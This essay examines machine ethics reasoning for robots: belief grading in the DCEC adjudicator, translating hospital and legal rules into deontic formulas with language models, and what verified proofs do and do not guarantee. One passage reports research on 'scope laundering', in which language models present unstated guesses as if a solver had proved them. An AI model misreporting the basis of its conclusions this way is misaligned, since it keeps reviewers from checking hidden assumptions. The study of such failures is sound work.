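An ethical decision can depend on reports from several agents. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine a NATO squad that has intelligence that terrorists are using a former hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. There may also be civilians inside. An adjudicator program must decide whether destroying the building complies with the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord et al. treat all the doctrine's conditions as settled except F2, which requires the net good to exceed a threshold. F2 holds if the people inside are planning an attack and none of them is a civilian.

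The adjudicator grades its beliefs from 1 to 4 according to what the other agents believe:

- **Level 1:** at least one other agent believes φ.
- **Level 2:** believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- **Level 3:** believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ.
- **Level 4:** every agent believes φ.

Each level from 1 to 3 includes the ones below it. One attitude is more reasonable than another if more agents have it.

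| Time | New report | Reporter's view of F2 | Adjudicator's grade for "F2 fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*1 | high-altitude drone: nobody is inside | fails | 3 |
| *t*2 | faulty low-altitude drone: someone is both inside and not inside | withheld | 2 |
| *t*3 | radar: two people inside are assembling a weapon | holds | 1 |
| *t*4 | repaired low-altitude drone: they are civilians with a car engine | fails | 3 |

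The adjudicator concludes that destroying the building does not comply with the doctrine. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented part of the reasoning in ShadowProver, which took 2.9 to 3.8 seconds to process each report.

The grades in the table do not match the definitions. At *t*2, one agent believes that F2 fails and one withholds judgement, so belief is not more reasonable than withholding and the grade should be 1. If we swap the conditions for levels 2 and 3 and count the agents with each attitude, the definitions give all four grades in the table. But the printed formula does not count agents. It requires only that if any agent has one attitude, some agent has the other, so when agents split two to one, it cannot identify the majority attitude.

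Counting agents also gives the right verdict for a poor reason. At *t*4, two agents believe that F2 fails and one believes that it holds. One of the two is the high-altitude drone, which believes that nobody is inside, although both the radar and the repaired drone have detected people there. Without its mistaken vote, the result would be a tie. A tie should still prevent an attack, because the doctrine requires F2 to hold, not just to be unrefuted.

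This weakens the paper's reply to an objection based on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem states that no method of combining individual preferences into a group preference meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one individual's preferences always prevail. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their agents submit arguments, not just preferences, and that the adjudicator compares their strength. But the definitions of the four levels depend only on how many agents hold each belief.

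Their 2024 paper revisits the scenario using IDCEC, with a dust cloud blocking the low-altitude drone's first view. The adjudicator now multiplies each agent's grade for "there is a threat" by a weight (¼ for the high-altitude drone, ¼ for the radar and ½ for the low-altitude drone) and takes the maximum. When only the radar has seen a threat, the result is 4 × ¼ = 1, or "more likely than not". After the low-altitude drone sees a harmless engine, the paper gives the result as −2, or "unlikely". But the weighted grades are then 1, 0 and −2, so the maximum is 1. To get −2, the adjudicator has to choose the weighted grade furthest from zero instead.

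### Are the grades arbitrary?

The developers have changed the scale repeatedly. RAIR Lab's *the deontic cognitive event calculus dcec* describes a planned scale with nine values, and later papers use thirteen, four and eleven. These changes have limited effect because the weakest-link rule and the comparison of arguments depend only on which grade is higher, so renumbering the grades in the same order would not change any verdict. The weights in the 2024 scenario do depend on the numbers, even though the same paper describes the grades as fixed values, unlike probabilities, and a quarter of grade 3 is not a grade.

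The order itself is harder to justify. The perception rule gives a belief grade 4 whether it comes from a clear view of a chart in daylight or a glimpse through smoke, and the testimony rule gives grade 1 whether the speaker is the head pharmacist or a confused visitor. A robot that has misread a chart will therefore trust its own reading over a pharmacist's correction. But the low grade for testimony would protect a robot from the lying operator in Briggs's example, because the robot can see the tower's real colour.

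### Many weak reports

Suppose three nurses separately tell the robot that the doctor did not prescribe the dose. Each report supports a belief of grade 1, and none of the four rules combines them into a stronger one, so the robot keeps its belief from the misread chart. Probability theory does combine the reports. If each nurse is right three times out of four, they make mistakes independently and the robot starts out undecided, each report triples the odds that the doctor did not prescribe the dose. Three nurses give odds of 27 to 1, and ten give odds of about 59,000 to 1.

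Giancola and colleagues accept that evidence accumulates. In the self-driving example, they grade the argument for braking higher because it relies on several observations, while the other argument relies on single observations. But they assign that grade by hand, since the weakest-link rule could not have produced it.

The rule also fails in the opposite way, because it doesn't account for how small risks add up. If a robot believes each of 100 chart readings at grade 4, it also believes at grade 4 that all 100 are correct. But if each reading has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%.

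The developers prefer grades to probabilities for several reasons. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that people rarely use probabilities, usually misuse them when they try, and settle disagreements with arguments. Giancola gives the example of a driver whose light has just turned green and who sees another car accelerating towards a red light. The driver thinks the other car will very likely go through, and waits, without calculating how often cars have done so. A robot that works with people has to understand this kind of reasoning, but that does not mean it should reason the same way. People are bad at probability, which seems a reason to let machines do the calculations.

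A more technical argument is that probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, even those nobody has thought of. Bringsjord and colleagues say an agent in their system need not be certain of such truths. But a logical truth follows from any premise, so under the weakest-link rule an agent with a single consistent belief of grade 4 also believes every logical truth at grade 4.

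The best reason to use grades is that numbers are often unavailable. A hospital can measure how often a robot misreads charts by testing it on charts that staff have already checked, and should then use the measured error rate. It is much harder to put a number on a nurse's explanation of why a doctor changed a prescription, so a rough grade may be the best a robot can do.

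## Turning written rules and situations into formulas

A robot with accurate evidence can still do wrong if someone has translated the ward's rules badly. Suppose the hospital's code contains the sentence "Do not withhold pain medication unless the patient is at risk." Let *w* mean that the robot withholds the medication and *r* that the patient is at risk. At least three translations are reasonable:

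| | Formula | If the patient is at risk, the robot … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬*r* → O¬*w* | gets no instruction from this rule |
| 2 | (¬*r* → O¬*w*) ∧ (*r* → ¬O¬*w*) | may withhold the medication |
| 3 | (¬*r* → O¬*w*) ∧ (*r* → O*w*) | must withhold the medication |

All three formulas forbid the robot to withhold medication from a patient who is not at risk. They differ about Mrs Jones, who is in severe pain but is breathing so slowly that morphine could be dangerous. Suppose a doctor examines her and prescribes a small dose anyway, and another ward rule requires the robot to give every prescribed dose. With formula 1, the robot must give her the morphine. In SDL, formulas 2 and 3 each contradict that rule, so a prover could derive any statement.

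Logic textbooks usually translate "unless" as in formula 1. Most hospital staff would probably read the sentence as formula 2, and a cautious pharmacist might want formula 3.

All three formulas also forbid withholding only if the patient is *not* at risk, so we cannot derive the ban for a patient nobody has assessed. A robot that assumes an action is permitted unless it can prove otherwise could leave that patient in pain. A defeasible rule could avoid this by banning withholding until someone establishes a risk.

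Even the choice of verb can change what a rule requires. If a programmer replaces "do not withhold" with "give", the robot has a duty to give painkillers to every patient who is not at risk, including those who are not in pain.

### Hand coding and controlled English

The most direct method is for an expert to write the formulas. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder codes only four or five pages of law a day and may burn out.

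Experts also disagree with each other. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When the coders worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly and only about 3% had the same meaning. After they agreed on a shared vocabulary, between 26% and 53% of the rules had the same meaning.

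Another method is to write the rules in controlled English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate by a fixed procedure. The Rensselaer laboratory has a parser that converts controlled English into DCEC∗ formulas in real time. It uses Grammatical Framework, a toolkit for writing grammars. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) surveys three other languages of this kind, including Attempto Controlled English. In Attempto, a phrase like "with a camera" normally modifies the verb, so "the robot watches a patient with a camera" means that the robot uses the camera.

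A controlled language would also give "unless" a fixed meaning, perhaps that of formula 1. An author who wants a different meaning has to know to add a second sentence about patients at risk, and otherwise gets an unintended formula without warning. Controlled English therefore suits new codes better than existing ones, because someone has to rewrite an existing code first and choose between the three readings.

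### Translation by language models

Language models accept ordinary English and are much faster than people. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, processed 81 pages of university policies in 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card. This would take three to four working weeks at the human coders' pace.

The system found 443 rules, labelled each as an obligation, permission or prohibition, and tried to translate it into first-order logic with deontic operators. It then turned the formulas into automatic checks on a database. The model, Mistral 7B, labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly but did much worse on permissions, mislabelling 22 of 75 as obligations. It produced no well-formed formula for 92 rules, mostly because the sentences were long or contained several clauses or bullet points.

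Horner and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on part of an Australian telecommunications code. GPT-4o with extra training on similar examples produced 45 rules, and 36 of them fully matched one of the 52 rules written by experts. This somewhat understates its accuracy, because the scoring penalised models for correctly splitting a rule into several parts or including valid rules that the experts had left out. Every deontic label in these comparisons was correct. Better models and prompts therefore seem able to largely solve the problem of confusing obligation with permission, but getting the conditions right is harder.

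The table gives typical mistakes from both projects.

| Source | Original rule | Translation | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horner and colleagues | a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or it has followed certain clauses | permissions to close it in those cases | no general ban on closing complaints |
| Horner and colleagues | the same rule | a duty to close the complaint if the customer consents | permission became obligation |
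| Kaewsawee and colleagues | students may live off campus from the second semester | students may live off campus | lost condition |
| Kaewsawee and colleagues | students must pay tuition before each semester | students must pay a fee | lost deadline |

Kaewsawee and colleagues use the last two translations to illustrate their method. The resulting database check for tuition requires only one payment, so a student who paid in the first semester would pass it in every later semester. Their system also recorded 12 cases of one rule overriding another, but it leaves reasoning about these exceptions to other software.

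A classifier that works on one kind of document can fail on another. When Kaewsawee and colleagues tried theirs on 200 lease clauses, its score for permissions fell from 0.78 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the classifier treated "shall" as a sign of obligation.

The test data can be wrong too. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates English into a temporal logic, which describes the order of events. It removed 48.43% of the benchmark data from its evaluation after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two strictest remaining sets. On driving law, its main difficulty was that the law's vocabulary did not match the basic statements available in the logic.

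### Checking a translation

One way to look for errors is to translate the same rule several times. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A language model translated each requirement five times, and a solver checked whether the results were equivalent. For twelve requirements, the formulas had different meanings. In an example about a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, the formulas differed on whether 33 and 40 themselves were acceptable. After the model rewrote the twelve requirements more precisely, all the translations of each one were equivalent.

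This method finds an ambiguity only if the model resolves it differently on different attempts. If the model always translates "unless" as in formula 1, the method will not flag the rule about pain medication.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) instead have a language model translate a rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using a separate language model to assess how much the meaning drifted between the original rule and the paraphrase. Rules that still failed the check after attempts at repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed.

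Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass their check. For example, a model might choose formula 3 and paraphrase it as "Withhold pain medication if the patient is at risk, and otherwise do not withhold it." Translating this sentence gives formula 3 again. A correct formula can also fail because the paraphrase is bad, so their system uses a model to identify which step went wrong before trying to repair it.

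Solvers can also check a whole set of rules. Hall and Eiers tested whether their rules were consistent, whether each rule's condition could ever be true, whether each rule could be violated, and whether any rule followed from the others. The solver reported two redundant rules. One states what the machine must do if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit, but another rule already requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit.

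Hall and Eiers advise an engineer to check whether the other rule is too strong. But both rules seem sensible, since the machine needs instructions for what to do when it has failed to keep the pressure up (a contrary-to-duty obligation). The problem is that the translation has no obligation operator, so it turns "the pressure shall stay above the limit" into "the pressure stays above the limit".

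Test cases can catch errors that these checks miss, such as the extra negation in the double-effect formulas. Kaewsawee and colleagues wrote examples that should pass or fail for 69 of their rules, and the generated checks scored 0.87 out of 1. For the rule about pain medication, we would need at least three test patients: one at risk, one not at risk and one whom nobody has assessed. The hospital has to decide the right answer for each patient before running the test, so it has to choose between the readings of the rule.

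People can also review the formulas, but they need a reliable explanation of what the formulas mean. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain policies for access to cloud computing fluently but reason about them imprecisely. Their tool uses finite-state automata, a simple mathematical model of computation, to work out which requests a policy allows, and a language model then simplifies the result. With these summaries, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of a task rose from 39% to 93%. A hospital could similarly give nurses a list, derived from the formula, of the situations in which the robot may withhold medication.

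### Reasoning in words or with a solver

A language model can also skip the formulas and apply the rules in words. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches on tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing rules. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks, but they tested models on sets of 28 to 80 hard cases. Models either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run. In the table, the score before each slash is for answering directly, and the score after it is for writing Prolog with worked examples in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100.

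| Hard cases | o3 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: calculate an amount | 33.5 / 15.2 | 15.9 / 33.1 | 41.2 / 21.6 |
| Tax: yes or no | 59.5 / 29.5 | 54.0 / 28.7 | 70.0 / 28.7 |
| Airline baggage fees | 37.8 / 90.8 | 28.4 / 52.3 | 6.2 / 85.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 52.6 / 49.4 | 71.5 / 61.4 | 7.2 / 63.1 |
| Housing law | 20.8 / 43.0 | 18.4 / 46.8 | 32.1 / 42.9 |

Neither approach is consistently better, and the margins of error are often more than ten points either way. The airline results are weaker evidence for using a solver than they look, because the models that answered directly had no worked examples. Without examples, o3 scored 18.5 with Prolog and Claude 5.7, no better than their direct answers. In housing law, all three models did better with Prolog even without examples. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher with both methods.

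A solver cannot correct a program that describes the wrong rule or the wrong situation. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that three of the models always failed when using Prolog. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as the taxpayer's filing status. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up parts of the law as they needed them. This improved some of the best results, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks.

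Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, separate translation from reasoning more directly. Five language models judged whether statements followed from clauses in real contracts, contradicted them, or did neither. Each model translated the text into first-order logic. The Z3 solver then gave a verdict on the formulas, and the model separately gave the verdict it said a solver would reach. All five models' verdicts were more accurate than Z3's verdicts on their formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts were 83.0% accurate, compared with 74.5% for Z3 using its formulas and 63.1% for the model when it worked only in words.

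Z3 did worse partly because some models wrote code that would not run, and partly because the formulas left out assumptions that the models then supplied without stating them. In 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the model answered that a statement followed or was contradicted when Z3 had found neither. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because an informal guess looks like the result of a formal proof.

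For a hospital robot, the solver's lower accuracy may be acceptable because, when a conclusion does not follow from the formulas, an engineer can look for the missing assumption and ask the hospital whether it is true. If a model fills in the assumption without stating it, the engineer won't know to check it. But a model can still invent premises when it translates text into formulas for a solver. Wang and colleagues describe a clause about returning materials for which a model added permissions and obligations that the clause did not contain.

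A solver can also help a model correct its answers. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in particular situations. It answered 55.4% correctly at first, 80.0% after being told which requirements its answers violated, and 98.5% when the solver also supplied a counterexample, a specific situation in which the answer was wrong. But the solver checked answers against the formal version of the requirements, so an answer that matched a mistake in that version would have counted as correct.

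Models can write proofs themselves, but a program should then check them. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs with Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, models often wrote proofs containing invalid steps that the same models rejected when given those steps alone. Checking each step with a program makes this inconsistency much less dangerous, because the program can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a weaker use of logic, in which a financial assistant receives formal rules in its prompt as guidance. These rules may improve its answers, but nothing ensures that the assistant follows them.

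### Terms with unsettled borders

People who agree on the meaning of "unless" may still disagree about who is "at risk". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Legal theorists call this uncertainty *open texture*. "Harm" has it too. An injection causes pain and breaks the skin, but most people would not call it harm when it cures the patient.

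A programmer can replace such a term with a precise definition. Suppose "at risk" means taking fewer than ten breaths a minute. Under this definition, a patient who is allergic to morphine but breathing normally is not at risk, so the robot must not withhold morphine. The programmer could add allergies to the definition, but there will be other cases nobody has anticipated.

Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, argues that machines have to reason about interpretation. Rules in ordinary language contain open-textured terms, which may allow infinitely many interpretations. The text alone does not determine which one is right, so people settle it by argument, for example about a word's ordinary meaning or the rule's purpose. A machine that cannot assess these arguments cannot reliably follow the rule in a new case or anticipate objections to its actions. Licato concludes that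 a machine should act on the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat.

One reply is that interpretive arguments can themselves be defeasible rules. Antonino Rotolo, Guido Governatori and Giovanni Sartor proposed a logic of this kind in 2015, in which arguments support or attack the claim that a text ought to have a certain interpretation. For the pain medication rule, we might write:

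- *i*1: In ordinary English, "at risk" covers any chance of harm ⇒ read it as "any chance of harm".
- *i*2: The rule is meant to relieve pain, and every painkiller has some chance of causing harm ⇒ read it as "a high chance of serious harm".
- *i*2 outranks *i*1.

The program selects the narrower reading and can show which argument won. If a lawyer thinks of a better argument, a programmer can add it as another rule.

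This is a good reply to anyone who thinks interpretation lies outside logic altogether, but it only partly answers Licato. Someone still has to think of the arguments and rank them, and the word "serious" is open-textured too. Language models can now suggest arguments the programmer has missed, though an argument that sounds persuasive may deserve a low rank.

Another option is to formalise only part of a rule. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) presents Logitext, a language that leaves some conditions as ordinary text. A language model evaluates those conditions, and a solver handles the logical structure. The solver could apply formula 2 correctly, but its conclusion about Mrs Jones would depend on the language model's assessment that she is at risk.

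Wang and colleagues propose leaving such judgements to a lawyer. A solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and the lawyer would decide whether to accept them. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can interpret a law authoritatively, and that it does so only for provisions that come up in a dispute. A hospital is in an easier position, because it can ask the people who wrote the rule what they meant and change the wording if they disagree.

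## What a correct proof guarantees and what it does not

Suppose the hospital has agreed on what "at risk" means, someone has translated the rule correctly, and a prover derives that the robot may withhold Mrs Jones's morphine. If the rules of inference are sound and every premise is true, the conclusion is true. A doctor who disagrees can also check the proof line by line and point to the premise or step that seems wrong.

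In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues contrasted this with Galactica, a language model from Meta that wrote scientific papers and invented some of their references. They want AI systems to produce a proof or argument for every output that people can inspect and a program can check.

Checking a proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Those premises include the ethical code, and a prover works just as well with a bad code as with a good one.

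### One prover and four ethical codes

A 2006 intensive-care demonstration by Bringsjord and colleagues shows this. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support whom doctors expect to recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain, which only a very expensive drug can control. Robot 1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and Robot 2 could delay the drug to save money.

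The demonstration uses Horty's logic of agency and four possible codes. For each code, the prover tries to show that the best outcome occurs, in which the life support stays on and the drug arrives on time.

| Code | Robot 1 ought to … | Robot 2 ought to … | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | switch off the life support | (no rule) | no |
| O | (no rule) | give the drug on time | no |
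| J∗ | switch off the life support | delay the drug | no |
| O∗ | keep the life support on | give the drug on time | yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues recommend O∗ for this reason. They do not ask about the worst outcome, but the same reasoning proves from J∗ that both patients come to harm. In this logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so the prover would also prove that Robot 1 may switch off the life support. The preference for O∗ comes from the people who ranked the outcomes before the prover started. Someone who thinks five lives outweigh one would rank the outcomes differently and could use the same method to choose J.

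The paper also concludes that the best outcome is possible only under O∗, but the queries do not prove this. Under code O, Robot 1 has no duty to switch off the life support and might leave it on, although we can't prove that it will.

Even the proof from O∗ that the patient stays on life support depends on a strong premise about the robots. The premise states that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *P*, then it does see to it that *P*. In Horty's logic, an agent's present choice cannot change what it ought to do now, so every obligation is also an obligation to have that obligation. The premise therefore means that the robots do everything they ought to do. This would be false if a robot disobeyed or its battery went flat.

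### Soundness without models

Logicians usually call a rule sound if no model makes its premises true and its conclusion false. DCEC's developers reject models as an account of meaning, so they need another definition. The 2024 specification refers readers to the 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues for soundness, but that paper leaves the proof to future work.

The planned proof would also be limited to showing that ShadowProver's algorithm derives only what a core set of inference schemata allows. It would not show that the schemata are right. A prover that applied I13 correctly would still prove that a robot with a flat battery gives the dose. When Bringsjord and colleagues write that "correctness is invariably proved" for their agents' actions, this can only mean that each step fits a schema.

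The schemata do not produce a contradiction by themselves, unlike the rules for Prior's connective "tonk". We can check this by removing the operators from any DCEC proof. We replace "*a* knows that φ" with φ, do the same for belief, perception, common knowledge, communication, desire and intention, and replace "*a* ought to do χ given φ" with φ → χ. Every schema then becomes a valid first-order inference. For example, I13 becomes "from Act, infer Act", and I14 becomes modus ponens. A DCEC proof of a contradiction from no premises would therefore become a first-order proof of a contradiction, and no such proof exists.

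This argument covers the rules but not what a programmer adds to them. Suppose the robot falsely believes that it gave the dose. Removing the operators turns this ordinary situation into a contradiction, Given and ¬Given. A different translation would handle that case, but someone would have to find a suitable one for each background theory.

### Can everyone obey the code?

If a prover finds no contradiction in a background theory before its time runs out, the theory may still be inconsistent. A model finder can sometimes show that the theory is consistent by constructing a situation in which every premise is true. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues recommended the model finder Paradox alongside the prover Vampire. DCEC, however, has no account of models for a model finder to use.

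Consistency would not be enough anyway. DCEC lacks axiom D, so a code that both requires and forbids the same act is consistent. It would be more useful to ask whether there is a course of events in which everyone does what they ought to do. The translation above supplies the right formulas, because it turns each duty into a statement that the agent fulfils it. The ward's rules become:

- Prescribed → Dose
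- Dose → ¬Alert
- ¬Dose → Alert

The robot can satisfy all three by giving the dose and keeping quiet. A code that unconditionally requires and forbids an alert becomes Alert ∧ ¬Alert, which nobody can satisfy.

Other conflicts arise only in certain situations. Suppose the hospital also forbids the robot from disturbing a doctor who is operating. The code still passes the test, because the robot can avoid the conflict by giving the dose. To find the conflict, engineers have to repeat the test for a case where the robot has missed the dose and the doctor is operating, leaving out the duty it has already violated.

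### From a failed search to a permission

A robot that treats actions as permitted unless it can prove otherwise relies on a chain of claims:

1. The prover found no proof of a prohibition in the time available.
2. No such proof exists.
3. The hospital's code does not forbid the action.
4. The action is permitted.

The second claim does not follow from the first if the search stopped early, or if it missed a proof, as ShadowProver's published loop can. The third does not follow from the second if the formal rules are too weak. For example, DCEC needs an extra axiom to extend a ban on killing to killing gently. The fourth follows from the third only if the hospital has adopted the principle that whatever the code does not forbid is allowed.

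The 2006 method handled failed searches better. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, the version of Horty's logic they used is decidable. They also treat a formula as unprovable only when someone has found a countermodel, which a second program can check just as it can check a proof.

DCEC includes quantifiers and mental states, but loses decidability and countermodels as a result. If ShadowProver finds no prohibition, it produces nothing that an engineer could check. This is a particular problem for the doctrine of double effect, because two of its conditions require the absence of a proof.

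Engineers could instead require a proof of permission before the robot acts, as the 2006 proposal does. If the prover times out, the robot waits for human advice. Waiting is a good policy for switching off a ventilator, but a robot that waits at two minutes to noon may miss the dose. The proposal also requires robots to fulfil their obligations, but that does not help if the prover times out before proving the obligation. The safest default depends on the action, so someone has to choose it case by case.

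### Verifying what an agent chooses

A proof about a robot's duties does not show that its software will act on them. Other researchers verify the decision-making program itself. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) use model checking, in which a tool explores every possible execution of an agent's code and tests each one against a logical requirement. If an execution violates the requirement, the tool returns it as a counterexample.

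This is feasible because Fisher and colleagues verify only the part of the system that makes high-level decisions. An aircraft's autopilot handles a continuous range of speeds and angles, but the agent that directs it chooses among a limited number of options. They recommend mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

A correct proof can guarantee that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it *believes* to be unsafe. It does not guarantee that the agent's actions will have good results, because no model of the real world is perfect. We judge people similarly, considering them safe if they competently use the information they have. This approach can distinguish a robot that knowingly causes danger from one that does so because its beliefs are wrong. That helps in assigning blame, but a patient can still receive the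 wrong drug if the robot's beliefs are wrong.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to ethics by proving that an agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the test case, an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, then damage to itself, then damage to property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker covered every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field. If the aircraft's camera mistakes a crowded field for an empty one, the aircraft lands on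 the crowd and the theorem still holds, because the theorem covers only what the aircraft chooses given its beliefs.

In another project, Dennis and colleagues verified a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They proved that it would choose a task that violated the third law, which tells robots to protect themselves, only if every alternative violated the first or second law. Dennis and Fisher point out that such a proof establishes that the program follows its ethical preferences, but not that those preferences match what the people affected would want.

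### Bugs in verified software

Even a verified program runs on other software. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a version of zlib, a data compression program. Its developers had verified it in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. The first could make the program unavailable, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on to run.

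A ward robot could fail in both ways. Its makers might prove that it gives every prescribed dose but forget to specify that it must not give the same dose twice. Or the proof could be complete, but a fault in lower-level software could send the wrong signal to the dispenser. Small programs can also have missing or inadequate specifications. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an argument that most verified versions of "leftpad", a tiny program that pads text to a given length, contain bugs.

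Proof checkers can be wrong too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Three days later, according to Openwall (2026), someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and a separate checker both accepted it before a researcher traced it to a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then showed Lean marking a bogus proof of that theorem as checked, though the proof was tiny compared with Anthropic's genuine one, which takes 13 million lines.

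These failures are a weak reason to give up on proof. Researchers found and fixed the faults, and only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug fixed in Lean in July. An honest hospital might never encounter it, but one that installs ethical modules from strangers should run the checker separately from the software it checks. For ShadowProver, the easiest protection would be a small independent program that checks each step of its proofs. Mistakes in the large search program then couldn't get a bad proof accepted, although they could still cause it to miss a prohibition.

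### Can a norm be true?

The guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion assumes that norms can be true, but according to Jørgensen's dilemma they are neither true nor false. We can keep the guarantee by treating the robot's formulas as reports of what a code requires, but then the conclusion is only a report too. A proof from J∗ establishes that *J∗ permits* Robot 1 to switch off the life support. To conclude that switching it off is acceptable, we need the further premise that people ought to follow J∗.

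Proof-theoretic semantics also avoids the dilemma, since it bases validity on rules of inference instead of truth. But it weakens the guarantee, because we can no longer test a rule about norms by asking whether it preserves truth. Reading the formulas as reports therefore seems better for a hospital, which can check a report against its written code.

### From facts to norms

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality often move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Many philosophers have concluded that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a norm. If so, a robot cannot derive a duty from its floor plan, sensor readings and medical knowledge alone, and someone has to supply at least one norm.

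In 1960, Arthur Prior published a counterexample. Let *T* stand for "tea-drinking is common in England" and N for "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Ordinary logic allows both of these arguments:

- From *T*, infer *T* ∨ N.
- From *T* ∨ N and ¬*T*, infer N.

The general claim is false however we classify "*T* ∨ N". If it counts as a norm, the first argument derives a norm from a fact, and if it counts as a fact, the second argument does.

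Charles Pigden replies that the "ought" in the first argument is irrelevant to its validity, since we could replace N with any other sentence. The "ought" in the second argument does matter, but it is already in a premise. Hume's claim can therefore be restated to say that factual premises never yield a conclusion in which "ought" matters to the argument's validity. Prior's example does not refute this version, and it poses no danger to a robot with consistent premises. If the robot derived *T* ∨ N from *T*, it would need ¬*T* to get to N, and ¬*T* contradicts *T*.

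In the event calculus, a prescription can start a duty to give a dose, but only through a rule that prescriptions have this effect. That rule is itself a norm, although it is written as a description of what events do. DCEC's rules for perception are more troublesome. They apply to any formula, including an obligation, and imply that whatever an agent perceives is true. If a visitor pins up a note ordering the robot to unlock the doors, and a programmer records that the robot *perceives that it ought to* unlock them, it follows that the robot ought to unlock them. The programmer should record only that the robot perceives a note, and the hospital's norms should determine whose notes create duties.

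### Which code is right?

If a proof always needs a norm as a premise, people who disagree about norms can each have a correct proof. The preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* lists incompatible ethical theories among the known limits of machine ethics. Dennis and Fisher note that small changes in the presentation of a trolley problem can considerably change people's answers, so a survey might not reveal a stable code to adopt.

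A cautious hospital could allow only those actions that every plausible code permits. This rule might work for most of a robot's ordinary tasks, but it fails in the intensive-care case. Code J forbids Robot 1 to leave the life support on, and O∗ forbids it to switch the life support off, so the rule allows neither. The hospital could exclude J as monstrous, as most people would want, but it would then be making the most important ethical decision in the case before the prover starts.

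### A limit from computability

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that a robot cannot always do the right thing, even when everyone agrees on what is right and no facts are hidden. In the paper's example, a former villain has written control software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must detain her until it works out whether the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot ought to release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it is malicious.

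No program can decide, for all switch software, whether some input would make it dangerous. For any program B and input *y*, we can write switch software that, given an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of B running on *y*. If B stops within those steps, the software sends a train onto the closed track. Otherwise, it does nothing harmful. This software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous for some input exactly when B eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could judge all switch software could therefore work out whether any given program stops on a given input, which no program can do.

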